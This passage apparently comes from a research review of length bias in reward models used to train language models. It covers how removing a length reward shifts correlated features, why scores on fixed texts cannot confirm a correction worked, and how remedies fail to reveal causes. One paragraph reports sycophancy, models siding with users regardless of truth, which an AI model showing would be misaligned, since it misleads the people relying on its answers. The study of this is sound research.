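β is again the strength of the drift penalty, and the covariance comes from the starting model's own answers. In the earlier example, w was 0.004 and β was 0.04. If the covariance between length and the number of hedging phrases is 6, removing the length reward takes away 0.6 hedges per answer. The formula applies to quality as well. If the starting model's longer answers are better, removing the length reward makes its answers worse.

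Lamparth and colleagues use this dependence to prove that scores on a fixed set of texts can't show whether a correction worked. They construct four starting models and apply the same corrected reward to each. Every test on the fixed texts gives the same result for all four, even with perfect knowledge of each text's quality. After training, two models improve and two get worse, and in each pair one model also shifts in an unwanted feature. Developers therefore have to examine the trained model's own answers. None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed came with all the measurements needed to rule out substitution.

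They recommend checking at least length, confidence and sycophancy (a tendency to agree with the user regardless of the truth). Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter, after allowing for the model and the post. A length penalty could therefore encourage sycophancy, although their training experiment found no significant change in it.

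### Why a successful remedy does not identify the cause

A method can shorten answers without reversing whatever made them long. The 200-word instruction in MinimalLM saved 45.3% of tokens without changing the models' training, but that training could have been what made their answers long.

Reinforcement learning on quality alone lengthened outputs by 11% for Qwen3-4B and 10% for GLM-4.7-Flash. QGLAS then produced outputs 25% shorter than those of the starting models, so less than a third of the text it removed could have been added by that reinforcement learning.

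A weak effect is just as hard to interpret. Mistral-7B may have saved only 17.5% with the instruction because it follows instructions poorly, regardless of why its answers were long.

Trials that change only a suspected cause are more informative. Singhal and colleagues, for example, balanced the preference data and left the rest of the training unchanged. For length mismatch, such a trial would also need several human answers to each prompt. Without them, a method that shortens every answer by 30% looks equally successful whether the original answers were twice as long as human ones or already the right length.
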